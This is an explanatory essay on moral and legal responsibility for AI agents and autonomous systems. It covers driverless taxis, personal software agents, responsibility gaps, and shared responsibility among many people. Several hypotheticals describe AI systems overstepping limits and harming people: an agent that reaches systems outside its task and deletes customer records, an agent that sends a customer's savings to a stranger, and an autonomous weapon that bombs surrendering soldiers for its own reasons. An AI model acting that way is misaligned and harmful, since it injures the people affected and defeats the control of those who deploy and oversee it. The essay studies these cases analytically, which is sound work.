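# Responsibility and safety management for AI systems that act in the world

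## What it means for a machine to act and for someone to be responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or machinery, without a person approving each step. Such systems now carry passengers, order groceries and deal with strangers on their users' behalf. When one of them does damage, people turn to ideas about who is responsible for what, the safety management systems that organisations use to find and control hazards, and technical safety standards. All of these predate AI agents and were developed around human beings who act and can explain their actions afterwards. Applying them to a machine requires some vocabulary from philosophy, law and safety engineering.

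### Acting and advising

A system that only advises leaves the last step to a person. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares a generative AI tool that can draw up a travel itinerary with an agent that can also make the booking and check it against the traveller's other plans. A bad booking costs money as soon as the agent makes it, while a bad itinerary costs nothing until somebody follows it.

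*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) draws the line more exactly. An agentic system, on its definition, achieves goals for a user or another system by working out and carrying out a sequence of actions, and those actions call on other systems and change their state. In symbols, if the surroundings are in state *s*ₜ and the agent takes action *a*ₜ through one of its tools, the next state follows

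*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *T*( · | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *T* gives the probability of each possible next state. The action shifts the odds of what happens next without fixing the result.

In practice the border is blurred. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that nobody has an agreed definition of an agent. It separates two things that people tend to run together. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent: which systems it can reach, and whether it can change data there or only read it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a human who directs and approves every step, through approval at significant steps and approval only at critical ones, to a human who merely observes and may audit the actions later. (These details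 come from the January 2026 version; IMDA updated the framework on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) distinguishes two uses of "autonomy". Computer scientists use the word for a machine's ability to perform complex tasks alone, for long periods, in unpredictable surroundings. Moral philosophers use it for a person's capacity to act on thoughts and motives that are truly her own. However autonomous a machine is in the first sense, we can't infer from that whether it is autonomous in the second.

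Driverless taxis are the clearest physical case of a machine acting. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, provides more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The passenger names a destination, and nobody sits at the wheel. An automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, determines every lane change and stop.

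OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are an example of software that acts in the world. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* describes an agent with its own virtual computer and more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail. It can draft email, order groceries and book restaurant tables. According to OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can also log in to websites with saved passwords and pay at the checkout. The user still approves every purchase, but a dot does other work, such as watching apartment listings, in the background without approval at each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI says dots have become less likely to ask again for permission already given, so a software update can change which actions need a user's explicit approval.

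### The people around a system

Several people and organisations stand around any such machine, and later disputes about responsibility are mostly disputes among them.

| Role | Driverless taxi | Personal software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the system | Waymo | OpenAI |
| Deployer: puts it to work | Waymo | OpenAI, or an employer that provides the agent to staff |
| User: gives it tasks | The passenger | The subscriber or employee |
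| Supervisor: watches it and can step in | The trained specialist on a test drive | The subscriber, when approving a purchase or stopping a task |
| Bystander: bears the effects without using it | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers | People who receive its messages or whose details sit in the mailbox |

One party often holds several roles, and several parties can share a role. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that Waymo lets riders as young as 13 travel alone in some cities on accounts linked to a parent's. "The user" may then mean both the teenager and the parent. The chain of suppliers is usually longer for software. IMDA distinguishes the company that trains the underlying model from those that build the agent and those that supply its tools.

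The person supervising an AI system is in an awkward position. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while a safety driver sat inside to monitor the system. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) accept that the driver was negligent, but point out that she alone carried criminal liability, after a guilty plea, despite well-documented engineering failures.

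### Five senses of "responsible"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. If an assistant had just mopped the floor and forgotten to put out the warning sign, who is responsible depends on which of five senses of "responsible" we mean.

The customer is responsible for the breakage in the most basic sense, which is that he caused it. This sense implies no criticism, and a faulty gasket can be responsible for a breakdown in the same way. The wet floor also caused the breakage. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. Such a set might consist of wet tiles, a customer walking across them and a vase within reach of his arm. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not be sufficient. By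 this test, nearly every accident has many causes.

Preventing the breakage was the assistant's job. Philosophers use the term role-responsibility for the tasks and duties that come with a position. A manager can assign these duties badly. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, they say nobody can realistically be expected to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

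Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, trace responsibility back to being answerable, or having to explain what happened. They divide it into five parts: who answers, for what, to which authority, towards which affected person, and by what norms. For example, a shop assistant might answer for a missing sign, to the manager, towards the owner of a damaged vase, by the rules of the shop. They note that the sun can melt candle wax but cannot explain itself, so we call it responsible only metaphorically.

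Someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, because a good explanation can clear them. Perhaps the assistant delayed fetching the sign to help another customer who had collapsed. On Porter and colleagues' account, a person deserves blame only if the event was an exercise of their own agency and they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect.

A person may have to pay for harm without being to blame for it. Many people would think the customer owes the shop something for the vase, though he did nothing wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which a rental contract may charge the renter for part of a car's repairs even if the accident was not the renter's fault. In law, liability is a duty to pay for harm or to undergo punishment for it, and it need not involve moral blame.

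Causing, explaining, deserving blame and paying all concern something that has already happened, whereas the assistant has the job of preventing harm even on days when nothing breaks. People tend to blame whoever failed at a job that was theirs, so a failure of prevention can also lead to blame. Although payment follows an accident, the parties can agree beforehand who will pay, as they do in a rental contract.

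The distinctions owe most to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1968 told the story of a captain who lost his ship. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* quotes the passage, in which the captain holds the winter storms responsible, a criminal court holds him responsible for negligence, a civil court holds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, cause, liability and capacity. Capacity is the understanding, reasoning and self-control that a person needs before anyone can sensibly blame them.

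### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if he had enough control over it and knew enough about what he was doing. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) presents these conditions as each necessary and together sufficient. On one standard view, which the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* outlines, control requires that the person could have done otherwise.

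The knowledge condition has several parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on a gym wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To blame him, we would want him to have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might result and (though some philosophers reject this requirement) some alternative action. But if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance may be his own fault and so may not excuse him.

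The same test applies to the people around a driverless taxi. The passenger chose the destination but had no part in the steering, so she does not meet the control condition. An engineer who worked on the driving software two years ago influenced how the car drives in general, but did not choose the particular turn that injured a cyclist. Philosophers disagree about whether she knew enough to be responsible. Some hold that a person must have foreseen the specific kind of event that occurred, while others require only that she foresaw that someone might get hurt. Hardly anyone at the company would meet the stricter condition. Many would meet the looser one, because everyone who builds cars knows that cars hurt people, and their responsibility would then depend on their control and on whether they took enough care.

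The usual view is that the car itself cannot be blamed. Porter and colleagues argue that this is because an AI system cannot choose to act differently, and no legal system treats one as a legal person. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, though whether such gaps really occur is disputed.

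Personal responsibility covers what an individual can rightly be required to answer for, take blame for or work to prevent. Social responsibility belongs to organisations, professions or society as a whole, and it extends to harm for which no individual deserves blame. The term does not refer here to a company's good works. The assistant's forgotten sign is a matter of personal responsibility. The shop is responsible for whether it keeps vases beside a walkway and whether it carries insurance for customers who slip, even if nobody can find the employee who chose the shelf.

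### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers start from different terms, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A wet floor, for example, is a hazard even before anyone steps on it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a dangerous event follows, and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

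Waymo's record in Los Angeles County shows why assessing risk requires both the frequency and the severity of crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) found that crashes involving the company's taxis tripled there last year, but the fleet had grown, and Waymo reports fewer crashes per million miles in each year since 2023. Around 80% of this year's reported crashes caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. So if the taxis crash *r* times per million miles, they have fewer than 0.01*r* crashes with a suspected serious injury over the same distance. Judging how dangerous the taxis are therefore requires knowing *r* as well as the percentages.

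Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC defines "safe" as free of risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends partly on society's current values. These definitions fit software agents imperfectly. A leaked mailbox causes no physical injury and damages no property in the ordinary sense, yet IMDA counts data breaches among the main harms from agents, along with wrong or unauthorised actions. IMDA's method is otherwise much the same and assesses risk by likelihood and impact. Impact is higher when an agent's actions are hard to reverse. An email sent to an outsider, for example, is harder to undo than a meeting booked in the wrong slot.

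An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and tasks, for which engineers designed a system. In November 2026, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which it carries passengers by stopping freeway rides across the US after a number of traffic incidents, though FOX 13 reports that freeway testing with trained specialists continues. A service area on a map is slightly different because it can also depend on permission. Waymo's taxis do not serve Los Angeles International Airport, but the Los Angeles Times describes continuing talks with airport officials, which suggests that the obstacle is permission rather than a limit of the cars. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent of an operational design domain is the list of tools, data and tasks that the deployer allows it.

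None of these definitions mentions fault. The procedure in the ISO/IEC guide is to identify the likely users, then the intended use and the misuse a supplier could reasonably foresee, then the hazards, and then to estimate each risk. If a risk is not tolerable, the designer reduces it until it is. The aim is to work out what must be prevented, so anyone who can remove a hazard matters, whether or not they created it. Blame requires a particular person who had control and knowledge, and assigning it does not remove the hazard; the Arizona conviction repaired nothing in the vehicle. A user who ignores the manual may well deserve blame, but under the guide the designer should still plan for such users.

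Trying to assign blame can make it harder to find out what happened, since people who fear blame may not tell an investigator. NHS England advises those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues worry that too much of this caution can keep investigators from learning what a causal analysis would show. They argue that causing a harm is only one of the conditions for blame or liability, so an investigator can establish causation without deciding whether the other conditions are met.

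## Whether blame goes missing when no person performs the act

When a machine selects the act, the people around it may lack the control and knowledge that blame usually requires. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and philosophers have since argued about whether such gaps exist and whether they would matter.

### The argument from learning machines

Responsibility for an ordinary machine rests with whoever controls it. The manufacturer describes, usually in a manual, what the device will do in normal use. An operator who knows this can predict the device's behavior, and so takes over responsibility for it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

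A machine that keeps learning after it is sold disrupts this arrangement. Matthias describes the elevators of a ninety-floor tower, whose control software learns by trial and error. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software should keep idle elevators waiting there, then stop doing so when the conference ends. It can't adapt without trying things that turn out badly. It might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best achievable average, but can't predict what the elevators will do on a given afternoon. In another of his examples, a robot pet's software adopts a galloping gait because it saves battery power, and the robot injures a child while galloping.

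His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what brought it about.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So neither of them deserves blame for what it does there.
4. Nobody else had the control that they lacked.
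5. So nobody deserves blame, and it would be unjust to blame someone anyway.

To support the claim about lost control, Matthias describes how programming has changed. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as facts or rules, so engineers can learn how it behaves only by testing it. If it keeps learning in use, the weights keep changing and earlier test results may no longer hold. An agent that works far from its maker may also do damage long before the maker hears of it. Matthias doesn't think society will give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

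One of Matthias's own examples is a problem for his argument. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. He then imagines a vehicle that learns to judge the terrain for itself and falls into a hole in the same way, and he counts this as a responsibility gap. Nobody had enough control in either case, so if the first loss is an ordinary accident, we need a reason to regard the second as something worse. He points to society's growing dependence on learning machines, which suggests that such cases will become common, but being common does not make them more than accidents.

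### Weapons and war crimes

It is harder to accept that nobody is to blame when people are massacred than when a meeting is missed. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The system did not make a targeting error but had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same for those reasons would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whether to charge the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine.

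The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may do things that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for such acts to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

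An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow thinks this may work while "autonomous" only means somewhat unpredictable, but that it becomes unfair to the officer once a weapon really selects its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but don't determine them.

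As for the machine itself, Sparrow holds that we can blame only something we could also punish, and that punishment has to involve suffering. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A machine could make far better battlefield decisions than any human without being able to suffer in this way. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

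Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion than Matthias because he adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires that somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths. He argues that killing people without this treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can bear responsibility for what it does. Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop this rule because combat will get faster and communication links are vulnerable. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already offers a way to settle who is responsible.

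The weakest step is the assumption that if the machine acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. A man who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer chose freely to commit it. So the weapon's autonomy is not enough to clear the officer. The only thing that might clear him is that he could not have known what would happen.

### Four gaps, and the wish to punish

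Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has treated several different problems as one. They call the problem Matthias described a culpability gap. Suppose a car with an automated driving system has an avoidable crash that no single person could have predicted or prevented. The carmaker, the supplier of its digital systems, the company behind the learning component and the driver may all have good excuses. Large bureaucracies and corporations can produce the same problem without learning machines, so these machines did not create it.

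A moral accountability gap affects the explanations people give one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient. A public accountability gap affects the explanations officials owe to citizens. Some US states allocated welfare benefits with digital systems from private contractors, who could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. An active responsibility gap affects the duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that it is not her job to limit her products' effects on people's privacy and well-being.

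Only the culpability gap depends on the claim that nobody had enough control. The doctor's difficulty would shrink if diagnostic systems came with reasons doctors could use. A state could require disclosure in its contracts. The manager has a responsibility but fails to see it, so "gap" is an odd word for her failing.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about culpability gaps partly for practical reasons. People who have an excuse ready have less incentive to take care, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a related danger, the retribution gap. People who suffer a serious wrong want somebody to punish, even when a machine did the harm and no fitting target exists. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists Danaher among several writers who discuss the lack of an "appropriate subject of punishment". Santoni de Sio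 and Mecacci note that the retribution gap may lead people to look for scapegoats. Because the gap is partly psychological, it could exist even if every philosopher agreed that the harm was a blameless accident.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), describes a case that is useful for testing the replies. David manages an excellent care home where robots help residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe, and each robot adapts its pressure and speed to the person it lifts. One day a resident called Tom expresses a preference in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

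Nobody foresaw this particular accident. David and the developers surely knew, however, that a lifting robot might some day hurt somebody. Matthias considers this sort of knowledge in a footnote and dismisses it, on the ground that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That seems too quick. If each trip in a driverless taxi carried a chance *p* of injuring someone, independently of the others, the chance of at least one injury in *n* trips would be

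1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* were one in a million. For a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week, the chance of an injury in a given week would be about 39%, and over a year an injury would be practically certain. The company could not predict which trip would cause an injury, but it would know to expect one. Whether it deserved blame would depend on what it did with that knowledge. If it decided against a cheap repair, for example, we would have good reason to blame it.

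Matthias partly concedes the point, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly warning of the dangers, but he sets this aside as a separate matter. Several critics consider it the main issue. The philosopher Peter Königs holds that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led a system to cause harm clearly deserves blame, however autonomous the system is. On this view, a responsibility gap can arise only when the harm did not result from anyone's carelessness or malice.

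Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reach a similar result by tracing blame back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may have been unable to brake in time, but he could have left the car at home. Similarly, engineers who had no direct control over a self-driving car when it crashed may deserve blame for an earlier failure in building it. Tracing also answers the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong for that purpose deserves blame for doing so.

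Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), disputes Königs's reply. He argues that once a robot makes its own decisions, even a perfectly conscientious company has no control over what it does, so harm does not show whether the company was negligent. But his argument covers only robots that are autonomous in a strict sense, something like having free will, and he says nobody has built one yet. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) likewise sets aside all the military robots that existed at the time. Champagne's objection therefore does not undermine Königs's point as it applies to elevators, driverless taxis and Tom's robot, where designers can test, restrict and monitor what they build.

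Königs, like Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, finds someone to blame only if someone was at fault earlier. Tom can blame the developers if they should have tested the robots in a noisy room and never did, but he has nobody to blame if their tests were as thorough as anyone could reasonably ask.

### Answering for what one did not control

Porter denies that responsibility always requires control and knowledge at the moment of harm, and uses delegation as her model. David gave the robot a task that a member of staff would otherwise have done, and the people who designed, restricted and approved the robot had prepared it for that task. He and they all took part in the decision to delegate, and on her account the harm is attributable to all of them, meaning it is fair to assess them morally for it.

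The people who decided to use the system deserve blame if they were negligent. Porter adds that careful people can deserve it too, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk and the purpose of using the system did not justify imposing it. The lifting robots help residents and spare staff exhausting work, so David probably does not deserve blame. A home that bought the same robots to impress visitors probably would, even if it tested them just as thoroughly. Exposing people to risk for a poor reason is arguably a lack of care for them, so this may not quite be blame without fault. On Porter's account, though, the fault lies in the decision to use the machine, which people did control.

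Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses a less demanding standard for responsibility and so finds a great many of the people involved responsible. His central example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to say that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener calls a person in this position "strictly answerable". A person is strictly answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

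Kiener defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have good reason to take my children to the beach but stay at home, even justifiably, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, when the driver fails in his duty to protect pedestrians, that duty gives him reason to do the next best thing, which is to acknowledge his part and assure the family that he meant no disrespect.

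When an autonomous vehicle crashes, many people can be responsible in the way a driver would be. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software speeds the car up because it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both contributed, so Carol and Dan must both answer to the victims. So must testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed in smaller ways. Each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. But if Dan's settings make the car accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later, only Dan has to answer, because the fault in Carol's system did not cause anything.

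Shoemaker, whom Kiener discusses, would deny that the driver is answerable, because he thinks people answer only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident reflects no judgment of the driver's. Even if Kiener is right, he does not show, or try to show, that anyone deserves blame. A driver can avoid blame by showing that he was careful, so Kiener's account gives victims an explanation but nobody to resent. An explanation still matters a good deal to Tom, who may want to hear from David and the developers whether or not he wants to blame them.

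### Whether a gap would matter

Königs accepts that gaps in responsibility may sometimes arise but questions whether they matter. The most serious worry is that people who can't be blamed have no reason to prevent harm. He replies that careless people can still be blamed, so they still have a reason to take care. Simpson and Müller had earlier defended the same attitude by pointing out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this as long as engineers keep failures as rare as the technology allows and spread the risk fairly.

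Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that everyone knows roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still dispute what it means for learning systems. This is a good objection, because until people agree on how much testing a lifting robot needs, nobody can tell whether Tom's injury was a pure accident, and a developer can call almost any injury a pure accident. But it does not show that a pure accident would be a moral problem once we had identified it.

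Champagne argues that a "responsibility gap" is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. But if the phrase only means that a harm occurred and nobody deserves blame for it, it also covers landslides, and nobody is troubled that no one is to blame for a landslide. If it means that somebody ought to bear the blame and nobody can, it does name a problem, but Königs can reply that accidents caused by careful people are not examples of it.

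Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps in this second sense are impossible, because blame can't be both fitting and impossible to assign. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody, and since there can't be a reason to do something impossible, somebody must be available to blame. The argument is valid, but it works only against people who say that blame is fitting in these cases. Matthias could accept it and say that blame is not fitting, since nobody had control, and that a society used to finding culprits will find this hard to live with. A later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), calls the current concept defective and proposes to replace it with two narrower ones.

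Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think that comparisons with humans mislead. Sparrow remarks that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge, which makes it seem that the weapon's act must deserve the same blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest comparing machines with young children instead, since nobody is disturbed when a small child escapes blame. But this comparison can also support the opposite view, since armies of children frighten Sparrow precisely because they kill and nobody bears responsibility for the deaths.

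Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the question of blame with one about control. They use "moral control" to mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it had it, for example by slowing down near children. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In their view, a drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable. A sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may have no gap, however terrible the result.

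Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps through safety engineering, restrictions on use or meaningful human control. An engineer can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt, and doesn't need to prove negligence to find one. If Tom's robot was more dangerous than is acceptable for a lifting robot, it had a control gap even if nobody knew yet. Blame for the gap, however, depends on whether somebody neglected the duty to close it. If the risk was acceptable, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the injury an accident.

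### Taking the blame by choice

Champagne and Tonkens propose a way to assign responsibility when nobody deserves blame for what a machine did. A person of high rank, such as a general or a president, would accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this a "blank check" because the person does not know what she will have to answer for. A ship's captain already accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job, even when nothing she did led to it. Champagne and Tonkens consider the arrangement fair because the official consents freely and gets the prestige of high office in return. She would also get the credit if the machines did well. They argue that nobody should deploy the weapons unless someone accepts this responsibility.

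Champagne and Tonkens accept that the signatory need have no causal link to the act. The two are connected because people agree that they are, just as people agree that the word "chair" stands for chairs. But deserving blame depends on what a person did and knew, and signing a paper changes neither. A mother who offers to take the blame for her son's theft may pay the fine or even go to prison, but she does not become a thief. Champagne and Tonkens reply that perhaps we should stop requiring a causal link in automated warfare. Dropping the requirement would provide someone to punish, but it would not show that the signatory deserved the punishment.

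A general who signs for a weapon that she has good reason to distrust deserves blame for signing recklessly, and no special theory is needed to explain why. If she checked everything she could, by signing she still took on duties to explain, resign or accept a penalty. People create duties for themselves whenever they make a promise, so this part of the proposal is much easier to believe. A junior officer may feel pressure to sign and find it hard to refuse. Champagne and Tonkens say that a signature under duress does not count and that responsibility would then arguably fall on whoever applied the pressure.

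Kiener thinks that people can also take responsibility after the event. Kiener (2025), a book built around the lorry driver, presents this as a possible "normative power", an ability to change what people owe one another just by expressing the intention to do so. For example, a patient who consents to an operation permits the surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault. If David told Tom, "I take responsibility for this", he might similarly give Tom a new claim on him, perhaps to an apology or to help during recovery.

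Nyholm and Lang recommend something similar for opaque AI systems in healthcare. They want doctors, developers and other stakeholders to take on some moral responsibility for things for which they are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy. Worded this way, the proposal avoids the objection that nobody can become blameworthy at will, because it does not claim that anyone can. However, it leaves the culpability gap open and only adds other kinds of responsibility.

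### When everyone took care

Suppose the developers tested the robot thoroughly, David had good reasons to use it, and the risk was low enough to be acceptable. Then there is nobody Tom can fairly resent. He still has a claim to an explanation if Kiener is right, and to whatever David or the developers choose to take on. He may also have a claim to money, which does not depend on blame.

Whether that lack counts as a loss depends partly on an older disagreement that, according to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), underlies much of this debate. Some philosophers think that facts about a person's control and knowledge settle whether she is responsible, and that resentment is right only when it fits those facts. Others, following P.F. Strawson, think that being responsible means being a fitting target for resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. Oimann and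 Tollon found no author who holds the second view and also believes in responsibility gaps. That makes sense, since a gap appears when a fixed standard for blame excludes everyone, and people who think the standard comes from human practices can expect those practices to adapt.

*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of harm done to them by a machine, and treats attitudes such as resentment as an important part of this. Tom's family may well be angry with David, and their anger is understandable even if he does not deserve it. If they act on it by demanding his dismissal, he becomes the scapegoat that the retribution gap is likely to produce.

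The excuse that protects David and the developers does not last, however. They could not have been expected to know that an unusual request and a lawnmower would together make the robot pull too hard. Now they know, and so does anyone they report it to. If they leave the robots as they are and another resident gets hurt in the same way next month, the harm will have been foreseeable and somebody will be to blame.

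## Responsibility shared among many people, organisations and society

### The problem of many hands

The story of Tom's robot involves only a few people. Many more usually contribute to an AI system that could hurt someone, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) describe in *What's my role?*. Several organisations may supply the training data, open-source projects supply software, another company rents out the computers, and engineers, project managers, investors and regulators all make decisions that affect safety. Ryan and colleagues connect this with the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. Thompson was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

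Suppose an AI agent sends a customer's savings to a stranger. One engineer had given it access to the payment system, and another had removed a spending limit that was slowing down some tests. Neither knew about the other's change, and either change alone would have been harmless. A tester had also skipped one of several hundred checks. Each person was slightly careless at worst, so it seems unfair to blame any one of them for the whole loss.

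Thompson later discussed the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. Ryan and colleagues report that he thinks some people unfairly escape blame in such cases and others unfairly take it. He suggests creating oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different people. This involves more people, but it also changes what they can say in their defence. For example, a reviewer whose job was to look at all recent changes together could not excuse herself by saying that she knew about only one of them.

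Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think it is premature to conclude that in principle no individual is responsible when many people act. A vote is a good test case because it records exactly what each person contributed.

### Three managers and a vote

A company will release an AI agent only if a committee of three managers finds that it has been tested and that it can't reach systems outside its task. The managers decide each condition by a separate majority vote.

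| Manager | Tested? | Contained? | Ready for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes two to one, so the company releases the agent, although only Asha thinks it is ready. The agent then gets into a system it should never have reached and deletes customers' records.

Asha wanted the release and voted for it, so she is the easiest to hold responsible. Bruno can point out that he correctly said the agent was not contained. But if he had also voted no on testing, that condition would have failed and the company would not have released the agent. The company also would not have released it if Chen had voted no on containment. All three managers therefore caused the release under the test that Porter and colleagues recommend, which counts any necessary part of a sufficient set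 of conditions as a cause.

However, Bruno could have stopped the release only by voting that the agent was untested when he believed it was tested. The philosopher Philip Pettit has discussed a harder kind of case, which would arise here if there were a third condition and each manager rejected a different one. Every condition would still pass by two votes to one, and the company would release an agent that all three managers consider unready. Pettit holds that no individual is responsible for a decision like this. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reply that this follows only if voting against one's beliefs is not a reasonable option, and they think it is reasonable.

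They are probably right in the case of a safety committee. Bruno thinks that an uncontained agent is about to reach the public, and one misleading vote seems a minor wrong if it stops that. He may also have been able to stop it honestly by asking for a vote on the release itself, which Asha would have lost two to one. Whoever decided that the committee should vote only on the separate conditions could also have prevented the problem, and so has some responsibility for the release even without having voted.

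### Gaps, fragments and dictators

Braham and van Hees also ask whether any decision procedure could avoid such disputes altogether. On their account, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if she was capable of acting intentionally, her action helped to cause that feature, and she had an alternative that was less likely to do so. They then define three properties of a procedure:

- It has a *dictator* if one person can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.
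- It is *complete* if it never leaves a gap. For every feature of every outcome, at least one person is responsible.
- It is *uniform* if it never fragments responsibility. Everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

A proof published in 2018 shows that every complete and uniform procedure with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

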